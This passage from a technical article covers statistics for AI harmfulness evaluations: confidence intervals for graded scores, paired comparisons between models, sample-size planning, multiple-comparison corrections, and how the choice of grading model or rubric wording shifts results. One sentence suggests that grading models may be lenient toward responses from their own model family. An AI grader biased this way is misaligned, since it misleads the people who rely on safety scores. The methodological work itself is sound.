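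The choice between prior counts of 0.5 and 1 can still change the result in a close case. If a developer requires an upper limit below 0.12, the model passes with 0.5 and fails with 1. The team should choose the counts before the test and report both intervals when they lead to different decisions.

When no responses are harmful, a prior parameter of 1 may be preferable to the Jeffreys value of 1/2. With 50 responses, none of them harmful, the 95% Jeffreys interval for the harmful rate ends at 4.9%. If the true rate is 5%, 7.7% of samples of 50 contain no harmful response, so the interval misses the true rate more often than the intended 5% of the time. Brown and colleagues consider the Jeffreys limit too low in this case and replace it with the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is 7.1%.

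Earlier results can also serve as a prior, as Hariri and colleagues suggest for a new version of a model. This narrows the interval if the versions behave alike, but it can hide a deterioration. Suppose the old version gave 0 harmful, 10 neutral and 190 benign responses, and the new one gives 3, 4 and 43. The new version's observed score is 0.10, but adding the old counts to a prior of 1 for each label gives a posterior mean of 0.045, less than half the observed score. A test for whether an update made the model worse therefore shouldn't use a prior that favors no change.

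The Dirichlet prior also does not account for the labels' order from benign to harmful, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes about models of this type. The estimate of the harmful share would be the same if the four neutral responses had been benign. If neutral responses are near misses, a model that gives many of them is probably more likely to give a harmful one too, but the Dirichlet interval does not reflect this.

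### Do Bayesian intervals import assumptions?

With 50 prompts, the prior raises the estimate from 0.04 to 0.066, so it is somewhat reasonable to object that a safety claim shouldn't depend on the imaginary responses the prior adds.

A team that wants to avoid a prior can combine Clopper–Pearson limits. At *w* = 0.5, the score is the average of the harmful share and the combined harmful and neutral share. If each upper limit has an error probability of 1.25%, the limits are 8.4% for 0 in 50 and 21.0% for 4 in 50. Their average, 0.147, is an upper limit for the score with a total error probability of at most 2.5%. This is less precise than the corresponding Dirichlet limit of 0.127.

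The logit-*t* interval needs no prior either. It converts the average score to log-odds, applies a *t* interval to that, and converts the limits back. A simple version gives 0.015 to 0.103 for our data. In Arawjo's simulations of scores from 1 to 5, this method averaged 95.6% coverage, compared with 93.5% for the bootstrap. But it still estimates the spread from the observed scores, so it makes no specific allowance for a label that never appeared.

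Defenders of Bayesian intervals can reply that coverage, meaning how often an interval contains the true value, can be measured for any method. Bowyer and colleagues judge all methods by coverage, which is the standard frequentists set for themselves. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is also a quantile of a Bayesian posterior, the beta distribution that results from prior counts of 1 for harmful and 0 for not harmful.

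Their main experiment supports this reply less than it appears to, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior. Under that condition, a 95% credible interval has 95% average coverage by construction. The additional experiments with other true rates are more informative. When the rates clustered around 17%, the uniform-prior intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank fairly quickly with more data.

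A uniform prior can also give too little coverage. With 10 responses and a true harmful rate of 2%, a single harmful response puts the interval's lower limit at 2.3%, above the true rate. The interval therefore misses the true rate and overstates harm in every sample that contains a harmful response, which happens 18% of the time. The Wilson interval errs in the same direction.

Bowyer and colleagues' closest test of a Dirichlet posterior used F1 scores, which they calculated from a posterior over the shares of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Intervals with prior counts of 1 had close to nominal coverage and bootstrap intervals fell short of it, but they again drew the true shares from the prior. Neither this experiment nor Arawjo's tests a three-label score with a harmful share of 1% or 2%.

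A team can test an interval method by simulation before it runs the evaluation. It picks several plausible sets of true shares, such as 1% harmful, 8% neutral and 91% benign, which gives a true score of 0.05. For each set, it simulates thousands of samples of the planned size, calculates an interval for each sample, and counts how often the interval contains the true score. The team should check each set separately, because an average across sets can hide poor coverage at the low harm rates it expects. It should also count intervals entirely below the true score separately from those entirely above it, because the ones below make the model look safer than it is. The simulation measures only sampling error. It doesn't account for grader errors, although false alarms can make up a large part of the harmful labels when real harm is rare.

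## Comparing two models and choosing the number of prompts

Suppose the team sends the same 200 prompts to a second model, B, and gets 20 harmful, 40 neutral and 140 benign labels. With neutral counted as half, B scores 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.154 to 0.246. The model in the running dataset, now called A, scores 0.275, with an interval from 0.224 to 0.326. The two intervals overlap, but the difference of 0.075 is still statistically significant, meaning its own 95% interval excludes zero.

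### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

Two 95% intervals stay apart only if the scores differ by more than 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), which is 0.097 here. For independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2} = \sqrt{0.0262^2 + 0.0235^2} = 0.035,$$

so a difference of 0.069 is enough. The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two errors in full, as if A's score were always too high when B's was too low. If the standard errors are equal, two equally harmful models produce separate intervals only about 0.6% of the time, not 5%.

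*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives two safe rules for comparing independent samples. If their 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level. If one interval contains the other sample's estimate, the difference is not significant at that level. In our example, the intervals overlap but neither contains the other's estimate, so we can't tell from the intervals alone whether the difference is significant.

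Checking for overlap by eye can work if the intervals are narrower. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, simulated ecological comparisons between habitats and found that 84% intervals fail to overlap about as often as a 5% test finds a difference. The 84% intervals for A and B don't overlap, since A's starts at 0.238 and B's ends at 0.233. But the rule assumes independent samples with similar standard errors, and A and B answered the same prompts. Computing the interval for the difference is simpler.

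### Pairing by prompt

Some prompts elicit harm from almost any model. When both models answer the same prompts, an unusually risky sample raises both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared error. To use this, the team needs both labels for every prompt:

| | B harmful | B neutral | B benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful | 11 | 8 | 11 | 30 |
| A neutral | 4 | 16 | 30 | 50 |
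| A benign | 5 | 16 | 99 | 120 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 140 | 200 |

For each prompt, we subtract B's score from A's. The difference is 1 for 11 prompts, 0.5 for 38, 0 for 126, −0.5 for 20 and −1 for 5. The average is 0.075, as before, and the variance is

$$\frac{16 \times 1 + 58 \times 0.25}{200} - 0.075^2 = 0.1469.$$

Without pairing, the variance would be 0.1369 + 0.1100 = 0.2469. Pairing subtracts twice the covariance of the two models' scores. The covariance here is 0.05, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4.

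| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for A − B | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion formula, unpaired | 0.042 | −0.008 to 0.158 | 0.077 |
| Sample-variance formula, unpaired | 0.035 | 0.006 to 0.144 | 0.033 |
| Sample-variance formula, paired | 0.027 | 0.022 to 0.128 | 0.006 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the models were equally harmful. The proportion formula overstates the variance of half-scores, so the team would conclude from it that the models might not differ. With either correct variance, the team would conclude that A is more harmful.

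If the labels for individual prompts aren't public, a reader can still get the paired interval from the two standard errors and the correlation ρ between the scores:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B}.$$

Miller therefore recommends publishing the correlation along with the pairwise differences. The unpaired formula is correct when the models answered different random samples of prompts. When they answered the same prompts, its interval is usually too wide, with about 99% coverage in our example. If two models have opposite weaknesses, the correlation can be negative, and then the unpaired interval is too narrow.

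Pairing doesn't remove chance variation in the answers, which is independent for the two models. It also doesn't remove grader errors that affect one model more than the other.

The conclusion also depends on the neutral weight. If neutral counts as 0, the difference is the gap in harmful rates, 0.05, and its paired interval runs from −0.001 to 0.101, which includes 0. The evidence that A is worse therefore comes partly from its neutral responses, which is another reason to choose the weight beforehand.

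For 0/1 scores, McNemar's test considers only the prompts on which the models disagree. A alone was harmful on 19 prompts and B alone on 9. If the models were equally harmful, each of these 28 prompts would be a fair coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.087. The exact version of this test is better when harm is rare. With five disagreements that all go the same way, its *p*-value is 2/32 = 0.063, so the team needs at least six disagreements to reach the 5% level.

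### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap works like the percentile bootstrap for one model, except that it keeps both models' scores for each prompt drawn and computes the difference between the two averages. In our example, it gives almost the same interval as the paired formula. Drawing prompts separately for each model would break the pairs and reproduce the unpaired interval.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* recommends this method for graded scores. In its simulations with 500 pairs of 0/1 scores, the bootstrap's false-alarm rate stayed within one percentage point of 5%.

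When comparing two models, resampling again has to keep all versions of a prompt together, along with both models' responses to them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Any team can run this check with little effort, and a pipeline that often reports a difference between the two samples contains an error.

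Chandrahas also offers a permutation test. It randomly flips the sign of each prompt's difference, as if the two models' names were interchangeable, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. This gives a *p*-value but no interval, so his software adds a bootstrap interval.

### Several models or harm categories at once

Suppose the team compares A and B separately in ten harm categories. If the models are equally harmful in all ten and the categories are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of models, since four models make six pairs and ten make 45.

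The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the multiplier for each interval rises from 1.96 to 2.81. If the difference between A and B were one of the ten, its interval would run from −0.001 to 0.151 and no longer exclude zero.

Two other procedures find more differences. Suppose the three smallest of ten *p*-values are 0.004, 0.0052 and 0.014, and the rest exceed 0.05:

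- **Bonferroni** compares every *p*-value with 0.05/10 = 0.005 and accepts only one difference.
- **Holm's procedure** compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 = 0.0056 and the next with 0.05/8 = 0.0063, and stops at the first failure. It accepts two, with the same guarantee as Bonferroni: at most a 5% chance of any false alarm.
- **The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure** finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest *p*-value is at most *k* × 0.005, and accepts the first *k*. It accepts all three, because 0.014 is below 0.015. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted differences to 5%, but not the chance of having one.

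Holm's procedure suits a published claim that one model is safer in a particular category. Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice when a team is looking for categories that an update made worse, because missing a real deterioration usually does more harm than investigating a false alarm. The team can then retest the flagged categories on new prompts.

The correction has to cover every comparison the team could have highlighted. Chandrahas reanalyzed the results of nine models on MMLU, an exam benchmark with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. Correcting for only eight comparisons would have been too lenient, because the results determine which models are neighbors. He had only overall accuracies, so he had to use an unpaired test. With a paired test, more of the gaps might have been significant.

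A team can also run a single overall test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an F-test of whether any of the models differ. For two models, this is equivalent to checking whether the paired interval excludes zero. With more models, a significant F-test doesn't identify which models differ, so the team still needs the corrected pairwise intervals.

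One error bar per model can't replace a confidence interval for the difference between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that the difference between two similar models may have little noise, while the difference between either of them and a third model has a lot. A leaderboard should therefore publish the pairwise differences or the scores for each prompt.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

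**Power** is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. If the true difference is δ, the estimates vary around δ in an approximately normal way, and the interval lies above zero when the estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The probability of this is

$$\text{Power} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\text{SE}} - 1.96\right),$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Since Φ(0.84) = 0.80, a power of 80% requires δ/SE = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. The standard error is √(*V*/*N*), where *V* is the variance of the difference per prompt and *N* is the number of prompts. Solving for *N* gives

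$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

With the variances from our example, each model has to answer this many prompts:

| Difference to detect | Paired (*V* = 0.147) | Unpaired (*V* = 0.247) | Unpaired, proportion formula (*V* = 0.359) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 116 | 194 | 283 |
| 0.075 | 205 | 345 | 502 |
| 0.05 | 462 | 776 | 1,129 |
| 0.03 | 1,281 | 2,153 | 3,135 |

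For 90% power, the team needs about a third more. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

The 200 prompts in the example were barely enough to detect a difference of 0.075. If the true difference were 0.05, the power would be only 45%. The estimate would also have to exceed 0.053 to be significant, so every significant result in favor of the better model would overstate the difference.

δ should be the smallest difference that would change a decision, not the difference the team has just observed. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that power computed from the observed result is only the *p*-value in another form. *Resolution Diagnostics* gives an example from HellaSwag, a benchmark with 10,042 questions, where a gap of 0.46 percentage points had a *p*-value of 0.049 but only about half the questions needed for 80% power. Any result that just reaches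 the 5% level has this ratio, because (1.96/2.80)² is 0.49.

*V* has to come from a pilot or earlier models. At a neutral weight of 0.5, it can't exceed the share of prompts where one model's response is labelled harmful and the other's benign, plus a quarter of the share where the labels are one step apart. In our example this limit is 0.08 + 0.29/4 = 0.1525. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) uses the simpler limit for 0/1 scores, the share of items on which the two systems' answers differ, which was 32.5% in its pilot on grade-school maths problems.

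Miller calculates that one example requires 969 questions to detect a difference of 0.03, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between two scores. Each score has a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, so the variance of the difference is 1/12, which reduces the number of questions to 727. Our example needs 1,281 for the same difference, so no single number suits every evaluation.

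The same formula gives the number of prompts needed to test whether an update is acceptable. If an update may raise the harmfulness score by at most 0.05, it passes when the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase is below 0.05. If the two versions are equally harmful and *V* is 0.147, the update has an 80% chance of passing with 462 prompts. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because a very small test would almost always produce one.

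Making multiple comparisons requires more prompts, because a larger, corrected multiplier replaces 1.96. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Correcting for all 666 pairs raised the smallest detectable difference at *n* = 100 from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations, and keeping it at 0.28 would take about 2.9 times as much data. With a correction for ten harm categories, detecting a difference of 0.05 in each would take 783 prompts per category. AIR-Bench has about 18 per category, which at our example's variance can detect only differences of about 0.25, even without a correction.

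The team also has to fix *N* in advance. If it keeps adding prompts and stops as soon as the difference is significant, the false-alarm rate exceeds 5%. *Resolution Diagnostics* calculates that using a significance threshold valid at every stopping point would roughly double the number of questions required on a benchmark of 12,032 questions.

### Repeats and related prompts

If each model answers every prompt *k* times, Miller's formula splits *V* into two parts:

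$$N = \frac{7.85}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{k}\right).$$

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the models, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances from chance in each model's answers and their grading. Suppose chance accounts for half of each model's variance. Then σ_A² + σ_B² is 0.123 and ω² is only 0.023, because the models largely agree on which prompts are risky. To detect a difference of 0.05, the team needs:

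| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 462 | 462 |
| 2 | 268 | 536 |
| 5 | 152 | 760 |

Sampling several responses per prompt helps more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Five responses per prompt cut the standard error of the paired difference to 57% of its one-response value, compared with 77% for a single model's score at the same intraclass correlation. Pairing removes most of the variation between prompts, leaving mainly chance variation within each prompt, which averaging reduces.

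*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found a similar pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical models near 50% accuracy, a difference had to reach about 11 percentage points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaged answers. All its data come from tests of correctness, so the gain on safety prompts could be smaller.

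For related prompts, the team multiplies *N* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of prompts per base prompt and *r* is the intraclass correlation of the differences rather than of the scores. This correlation is often lower because taking the difference cancels out the risk that a base prompt poses for both models. With five rewrites per base prompt and *r* = 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the required number of prompts rises from 462 to about 830, written from 166 base prompts.

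*r* can vary greatly between pairs of models. When *Resolution Diagnostics* grouped exam questions by subject, the factor had a median of 1.9 across nine pairs, but it was 31.5 for one pair whose gap came mainly from particular subjects. The gap between two models with different refusal policies could likewise come mainly from particular types of harm.

When *r* comes from earlier evaluations, a few of them may be enough. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu predicted the spread of single-model scores nearly as well from three earlier systems as from ten. If sources are limited, adding more variants of each hardly helps. At the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu found for maths templates, going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

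## Checking whether the grader is reliable

All the intervals so far take the grader's labels as given. With a reworded rubric or another grading model, the 200 responses in the running example might have received 45 harmful labels instead of 30, and collecting more prompts would not reveal this. Researchers who changed the grader but kept the same responses have often found that the score shifted by several times the sampling error.

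A team can compare a grader with itself, with other graders or with people. Repeatability is how often the grader gives a response the same label on a second run. Agreement between graders is how often two grading models, or one model with two rubrics, choose the same label. Only agreement with people tests whether the labels are right, because a program that labels every response benign is also perfectly repeatable and always agrees with a copy of itself.

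### Grading the same responses twice

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked graders to label records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe under a written safety policy. They ran each prompt three times at temperature 0. Two runs disagreed on 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini, so a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable labels.

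These random errors are easy to estimate by grading each response twice. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two scores for a response, the grader's variance per response is half the average of (*x*₁ − *x*₂)². For 0/1 scores, this is half the disagreement rate, or 0.034 when the two gradings disagree on 6.8% of responses. With 200 responses, this variance alone gives a standard error of √(0.034/200) = 0.013. A routine confidence interval already includes it. Grading every response three times and averaging the scores cuts the grader's variance to a third.

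Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy, and three annotators confirmed that each rewrite kept its meaning. Moving the exceptions into a section at the front changed more verdicts than rerunning the original prompt did, by up to 9.1 percentage points. For four small graders, the difference averaged 1.1 to 7.6 points across three kinds of rewrite. For the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, rewriting changed no more verdicts than rerunning did, although its reruns disagreed 6.3% of the time.

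Weng and colleagues found that replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. That is far more than any cosmetic rewrite changed, so their numbers don't support their conclusion that graders react about as strongly to cosmetic edits as to real changes of policy. Changed verdicts also don't necessarily change the score, because changes in opposite directions cancel.

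### Cohen's kappa

Suppose a second grader labels the 200 responses in the running dataset:

| | Second: harmful | Second: neutral | Second: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: harmful | 22 | 6 | 2 | 30 |
| First: neutral | 10 | 28 | 12 | 50 |
| First: benign | 2 | 12 | 106 | 120 |
| Total | 34 | 46 | 120 | 200 |

The graders agree on 22 + 28 + 106 = 156 responses, or 78%. Some of this agreement would occur even if both assigned labels at random in the same proportions. The expected chance agreement is

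$$p_e = \frac{30 \times 34 + 50 \times 46 + 120 \times 120}{200^2} = 0.443.$$

**Cohen's kappa** is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders achieve. With observed agreement $p_o$,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.78 - 0.443}{1 - 0.443} = 0.605.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for agreement below chance. It also has sampling error, with an approximate 95% interval here of 0.50 to 0.71. The team can get a better interval by resampling responses with both labels attached.

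Ordinary kappa treats a harmful/benign disagreement as no worse than a harmful/neutral one. The weighted form gives each disagreement a penalty $d_{ij}$ and compares the observed average penalty with the one expected by chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} d_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} d_{ij}\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ and $E_{ij}$ are the observed and expected shares in each cell. With a penalty of 0.5 for neighboring labels and 1 for harmful/benign, the average penalty is 0.12 and the expected one is 0.3745, so the weighted kappa is 0.68. Squaring the penalties to 0.25 and 1 raises it to 0.75. A report should therefore state which penalties it uses. The natural choice is the difference between the two scores, which is 0.5 and 1 when neutral counts as half.

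Neither version measures how much the harmfulness score changes between graders. In the table, the second grader's score is 57/200 = 0.285, close to the first grader's 0.275, because their disagreements mostly cancel. If another grader raised 20 of the 50 neutral responses to harmful and 24 of the 120 benign ones to neutral, but otherwise agreed with the first, agreement would again be 78% and kappa would be slightly higher, at 0.64. But the score would be 0.385, about four standard errors above the first grader's.

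By a common convention, kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial," so this grader would pass. Because graders can agree this well and still give different scores, the team should also report the difference between their scores on the same responses. The paired formula gives an interval of 0.081 to 0.139 for that difference.

### When almost every response is benign

If one label dominates, raw agreement can be high even when the graders never agree on a harmful response. Suppose two graders each call 7 of 200 responses harmful, but they pick different ones. They agree on the other 186, which is 93% of the total. They would be expected to agree on 93.2% by chance, so kappa is −0.04.

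Vishnubhotla and colleagues found this pattern. They asked graders whether responses about regulated advice and automated decisions were safe, then repeated the question with the texts translated into five languages. Command-A, a Cohere model, gave matching answers across languages 98.67% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic like kappa that works for any number of raters, was only 0.09. On the English responses, six graders matched 73.77% of the time, with an alpha of −0.04. For responses to violent and similar requests, they matched 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60.

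GPT-4o mini agreed with itself on every translated response about advice and decisions. Its alpha is undefined for this test because it always gave the same label, which makes chance agreement 100% and the formula zero divided by zero.

Kappa can also fall when the grader hasn't become any worse. Suppose two graders each flag 90% of truly harmful responses and clear 95% of the rest, with independent errors. If half the responses are harmful, the graders agree 86% of the time and kappa is 0.72. If only 2% are harmful, agreement rises to 90% but kappa drops to 0.23. A low kappa on a safe model may therefore reflect the mix of responses, and kappas from test sets with different harmful rates aren't directly comparable.

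Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays stable when a label is rare. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about indirect expressions of self-harm and distress, uses it for that reason. But AC1 would be 0.92 for the two graders above that never agreed on a harmful response, so a high AC1 doesn't show that graders agree on the label that matters most.

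No single coefficient works in both situations. It is better to publish the full table of counts along with the agreement on the harmful label alone. This agreement is twice the number of responses both graders label harmful, divided by the total number of harmful labels they assigned. It is 0 for the two graders that disagreed on every harmful response and 44/64 = 0.69 for the 3 × 3 table.

### How much the wording of the rubric matters

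In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang measured the effect of the judge prompt's wording while keeping the grading model fixed. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench's standard text set once, at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six, then labeled the responses harmful or not harmful using 12 judge prompts.

All 12 prompts defined harm in the same way, as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behavior. Half told the grader to assess the response claim by claim, and half asked for one overall judgement. Half also gave the grader an expert persona. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations. These are the harmful rates for DeepSeek V3, in percent:

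| Judge prompt | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, persona | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 21.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Overall, persona | 29.0 | 23.0 | 37.4 |
| Overall, no persona | 31.8 | 20.3 | 37.5 |

The rate varies by 24.2 percentage points across the table (95% interval 20.4 to 28.7), mostly because of surface wording. In the top row, where the instructions differ only in phrasing, it varies by 20.1 points. One prompt in that row describes the grader as "a senior AI safety evaluator" and gives a rate of 15.3%, while another describes it as "a seasoned content safety specialist" and gives 33.3%. Across the six models, the rate varied by an average of 13.4 points over all prompts and 10.8 points within a row. The variation was smallest for GPT-4.1, at 2.1 points.

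The 12 rates for DeepSeek V3 have a mean of 26.2% and a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The sampling error for 400 requests is √(0.262 × 0.738/400), or 2.2 points. The combined standard error for a result from one arbitrarily chosen wording is √(8.8² + 2.2²), or 9.1 points. Ten times as many requests would reduce the sampling error to 0.7 points but the combined error only to 8.8.

DeepSeek V3 is the extreme case, and copyright requests explain much of the variation. The harmful rate for HarmBench's 100 copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, probably because people can disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. These requests make up a quarter of the test, so they alone can move the overall rate by about 10 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3. A team testing for weapons-related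 help should measure the effect on its own results rather than assume they are uncertain by 24 points.

Rankings were more stable than rates. Zhang compared the rankings from different prompts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Tau averaged 0.89 between two prompts, so fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed places on average. The order changed mainly among models with similar rates. In 83.6% of bootstrap resamples, at least two prompts gave opposite orders for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by harmfulness.

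That figure overstates how arbitrary the order is, because one prompt out of 12 giving a different order is enough to count. In the original data, Sonnet 4.6 had the higher rate under only two of the 12 prompts. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12.

Differences between models also vary less across prompts because a strict wording tends to raise every model's rate. DeepSeek V3's rate exceeded GLM-5's by 5.0 to 15.3 points, depending on the prompt, and the standard deviation of this gap was 3.6 points. The standard deviation would have been about 10.7 points if the two models had been graded with independently chosen wordings. A team comparing models should therefore grade them all with the same prompt.

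Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell whether 13% or 38% is closer to human judgment. The study also used only one response per request and two labels. Adding a neutral label could reduce the effect by giving borderline responses their own category, or it could add another boundary that depends on wording.

### How much the grading model matters

Zhang also ran a version with three graders. Average kappa between configurations fell from 0.62 to 0.47, and Kendall's tau from 0.89 to 0.74. GLM-5 was more lenient than Sonnet 4.6 on the four prompts that both graders received, with an average harmful rate of 14.2% compared with about 17%. GLM-5 still had the highest overall average, ahead of MiniMax M2 at 8.6% and Sonnet at 7.9%, but it received only the third wordings, which had also produced high rates with Sonnet. To separate the effects of grader and wording, a team has to run every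 grader with every wording.

Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, had two graders judge the same recorded runs of AI agents, with 250 scenarios for each agent. The table shows the percentage that each grader counted as harmful, with agreement and kappa calculated from those percentages:

| Model tested | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Both | Either | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
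| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.0 | 23.6 | 19.6 | 50.0 | 69.6% | 0.37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.8 | 39.6 | 31.6 | 60.8 | 70.8% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8 | 22.4 | 18.0 | 33.2 | 84.8% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.4 | 19.6 | 7.6 | 28.4 | 79.2% | 0.30 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol is the tested model, the two graders' harmfulness rates differ by 22.4 points, while the sampling error of either rate is about 3 points. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates are close, but the graders agree on barely a quarter of the scenarios that at least one of them labeled harmful. Both graders rank the four models in the same order, but GPT-5.6 Sol is 17 points worse than DeepSeek-V4-Pro when Claude Opus 5 is the grader and only 1 point worse when GPT-5.6 Sol is the grader.

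Using the same grader for every model doesn't remove this kind of error. Claude Opus 5 was the stricter grader for every model except the Claude model, and the two graders differed most on GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs. We would expect this if graders were lenient toward their own model family, although four models are too few to establish it.

Jung and colleagues count a scenario as harmful only when both graders label it harmful. This makes each reported failure more credible, but it gives the lowest harmful rate of the four options, so it is the least cautious way to estimate how safe a model is.

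Zhang's *Beyond Creed* compares two graders, DeepSeek V3.2 and Sonnet 4.6, on 4,408 responses labeled REFUSE, BORDERLINE or COMPLY. The graders gave the same label to 83.8% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.637. Merging BORDERLINE and COMPLY raised kappa to 0.705, so part of the disagreement involved the BORDERLINE label. But in the most common disagreement, one grader chose REFUSE and the other chose COMPLY, which counts as full disagreement even under a weighted kappa. Sonnet was generally the stricter grader.

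The two-label kappa in that study also varied with the model under test, from 0.578 for Qwen to 0.806 for Llama, so a team can't assume that a kappa measured on one model applies to another.

The graders in *VEILED-SH* agreed more closely. Tan and colleagues had three graders decide whether responses to 2,001 prompts followed a reference policy fully, partially or not at all, so the labels measure fit with that policy rather than harm. Across 30 combinations of model and policy, any two graders chose the same label 84.6% to 98.7% of the time, and the share of responses labeled as fully following the policy differed by 0.5 to 7.8 percentage points between the highest and lowest grader. The graders probably agreed more closely partly because each policy listed specific things a response should do, such as asking a clarifying question.

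The choice of policy mattered much more than the choice of grader. Tan and colleagues derived each policy from one mental-health practitioner's judgements. When they scored the same GPT-5.6 Terra responses against three clinicians' policies, the share of full matches ranged from 37.0% to 77.7%. Their confidence intervals extend at most about 2 points on either side, but they were calculated with graders and policies held fixed, so they leave out the variation from changing either.

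### Adding grader variation to the interval

A confidence interval should include variation between graders when the claim has to hold for other reasonable graders, such as a claim that a model gives harmful responses 15% of the time. A team can leave this variation out if it tracks releases with one fixed grader and rubric and claims only that this grader's score went up or down.

The team can collect these data fairly easily by regrading the responses it already has. A reasonable design is to use two or three grading models from different companies, give each several wordings of the rubric, and grade a subset of the responses two or three times to measure repeatability. The team should choose the main grader and wording in advance so that it can't pick the most favorable score.

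Suppose four graders score the running dataset at 0.25, 0.275, 0.31 and 0.33. The simplest honest report gives the main result, 0.275, and the range across graders, 0.25 to 0.33. Adding sampling error at both ends widens the range to about 0.20 to 0.38. This range has no stated coverage, and it tends to widen as the team tries more graders, so the report should include the number tried.

A variance-components model turns the same data into a standard error. It splits the score that grader *g* gives to response *i* into an overall average, a part for the response, a part for the grader's general strictness, and a remainder:

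$$x_{ig} = \mu + a_i + b_g + e_{ig}.$$

If $V_a$, $V_b$ and $V_e$ are the variances of the last three parts, the average over *n* responses and *G* graders has the variance

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{V_a}{n} + \frac{V_b}{G} + \frac{V_e}{nG}.$$

More responses reduce the first and last terms, but only more graders reduce the middle one. The four scores average 0.291 and have a standard deviation of 0.036. The sampling error is about 0.026, so the standard error for one arbitrarily chosen grader is √(0.026² + 0.036²) = 0.044. For the average of the four, it is √(0.026² + 0.036²/4) = 0.032.

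In Zhang's DeepSeek V3 data, the same formula gives a lower standard error for grading fewer responses with more wordings. The standard error is 9.1 points for 400 responses graded with one wording, but 6.2 points for 100 responses graded with four wordings each, which takes the same number of grader calls.

These calculations treat the wordings as independent draws, which they may not be. Wording 3 gave the highest rate in every row for DeepSeek V3. If the 12 prompts form three families, the standard error from wording after averaging all of them is 5.1 points, not 2.5. A standard deviation estimated from a few graders is also imprecise. With four graders, an estimate of 0.036 is compatible with a true value from 0.02 to 0.13.

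Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, use a Bayesian regression that estimates the graders' strictness together with the differences between models. For our three ordered labels, coded 0, 1 and 2, the model is

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{label} \le k) = c_k - \phi, \qquad \phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}}.$$

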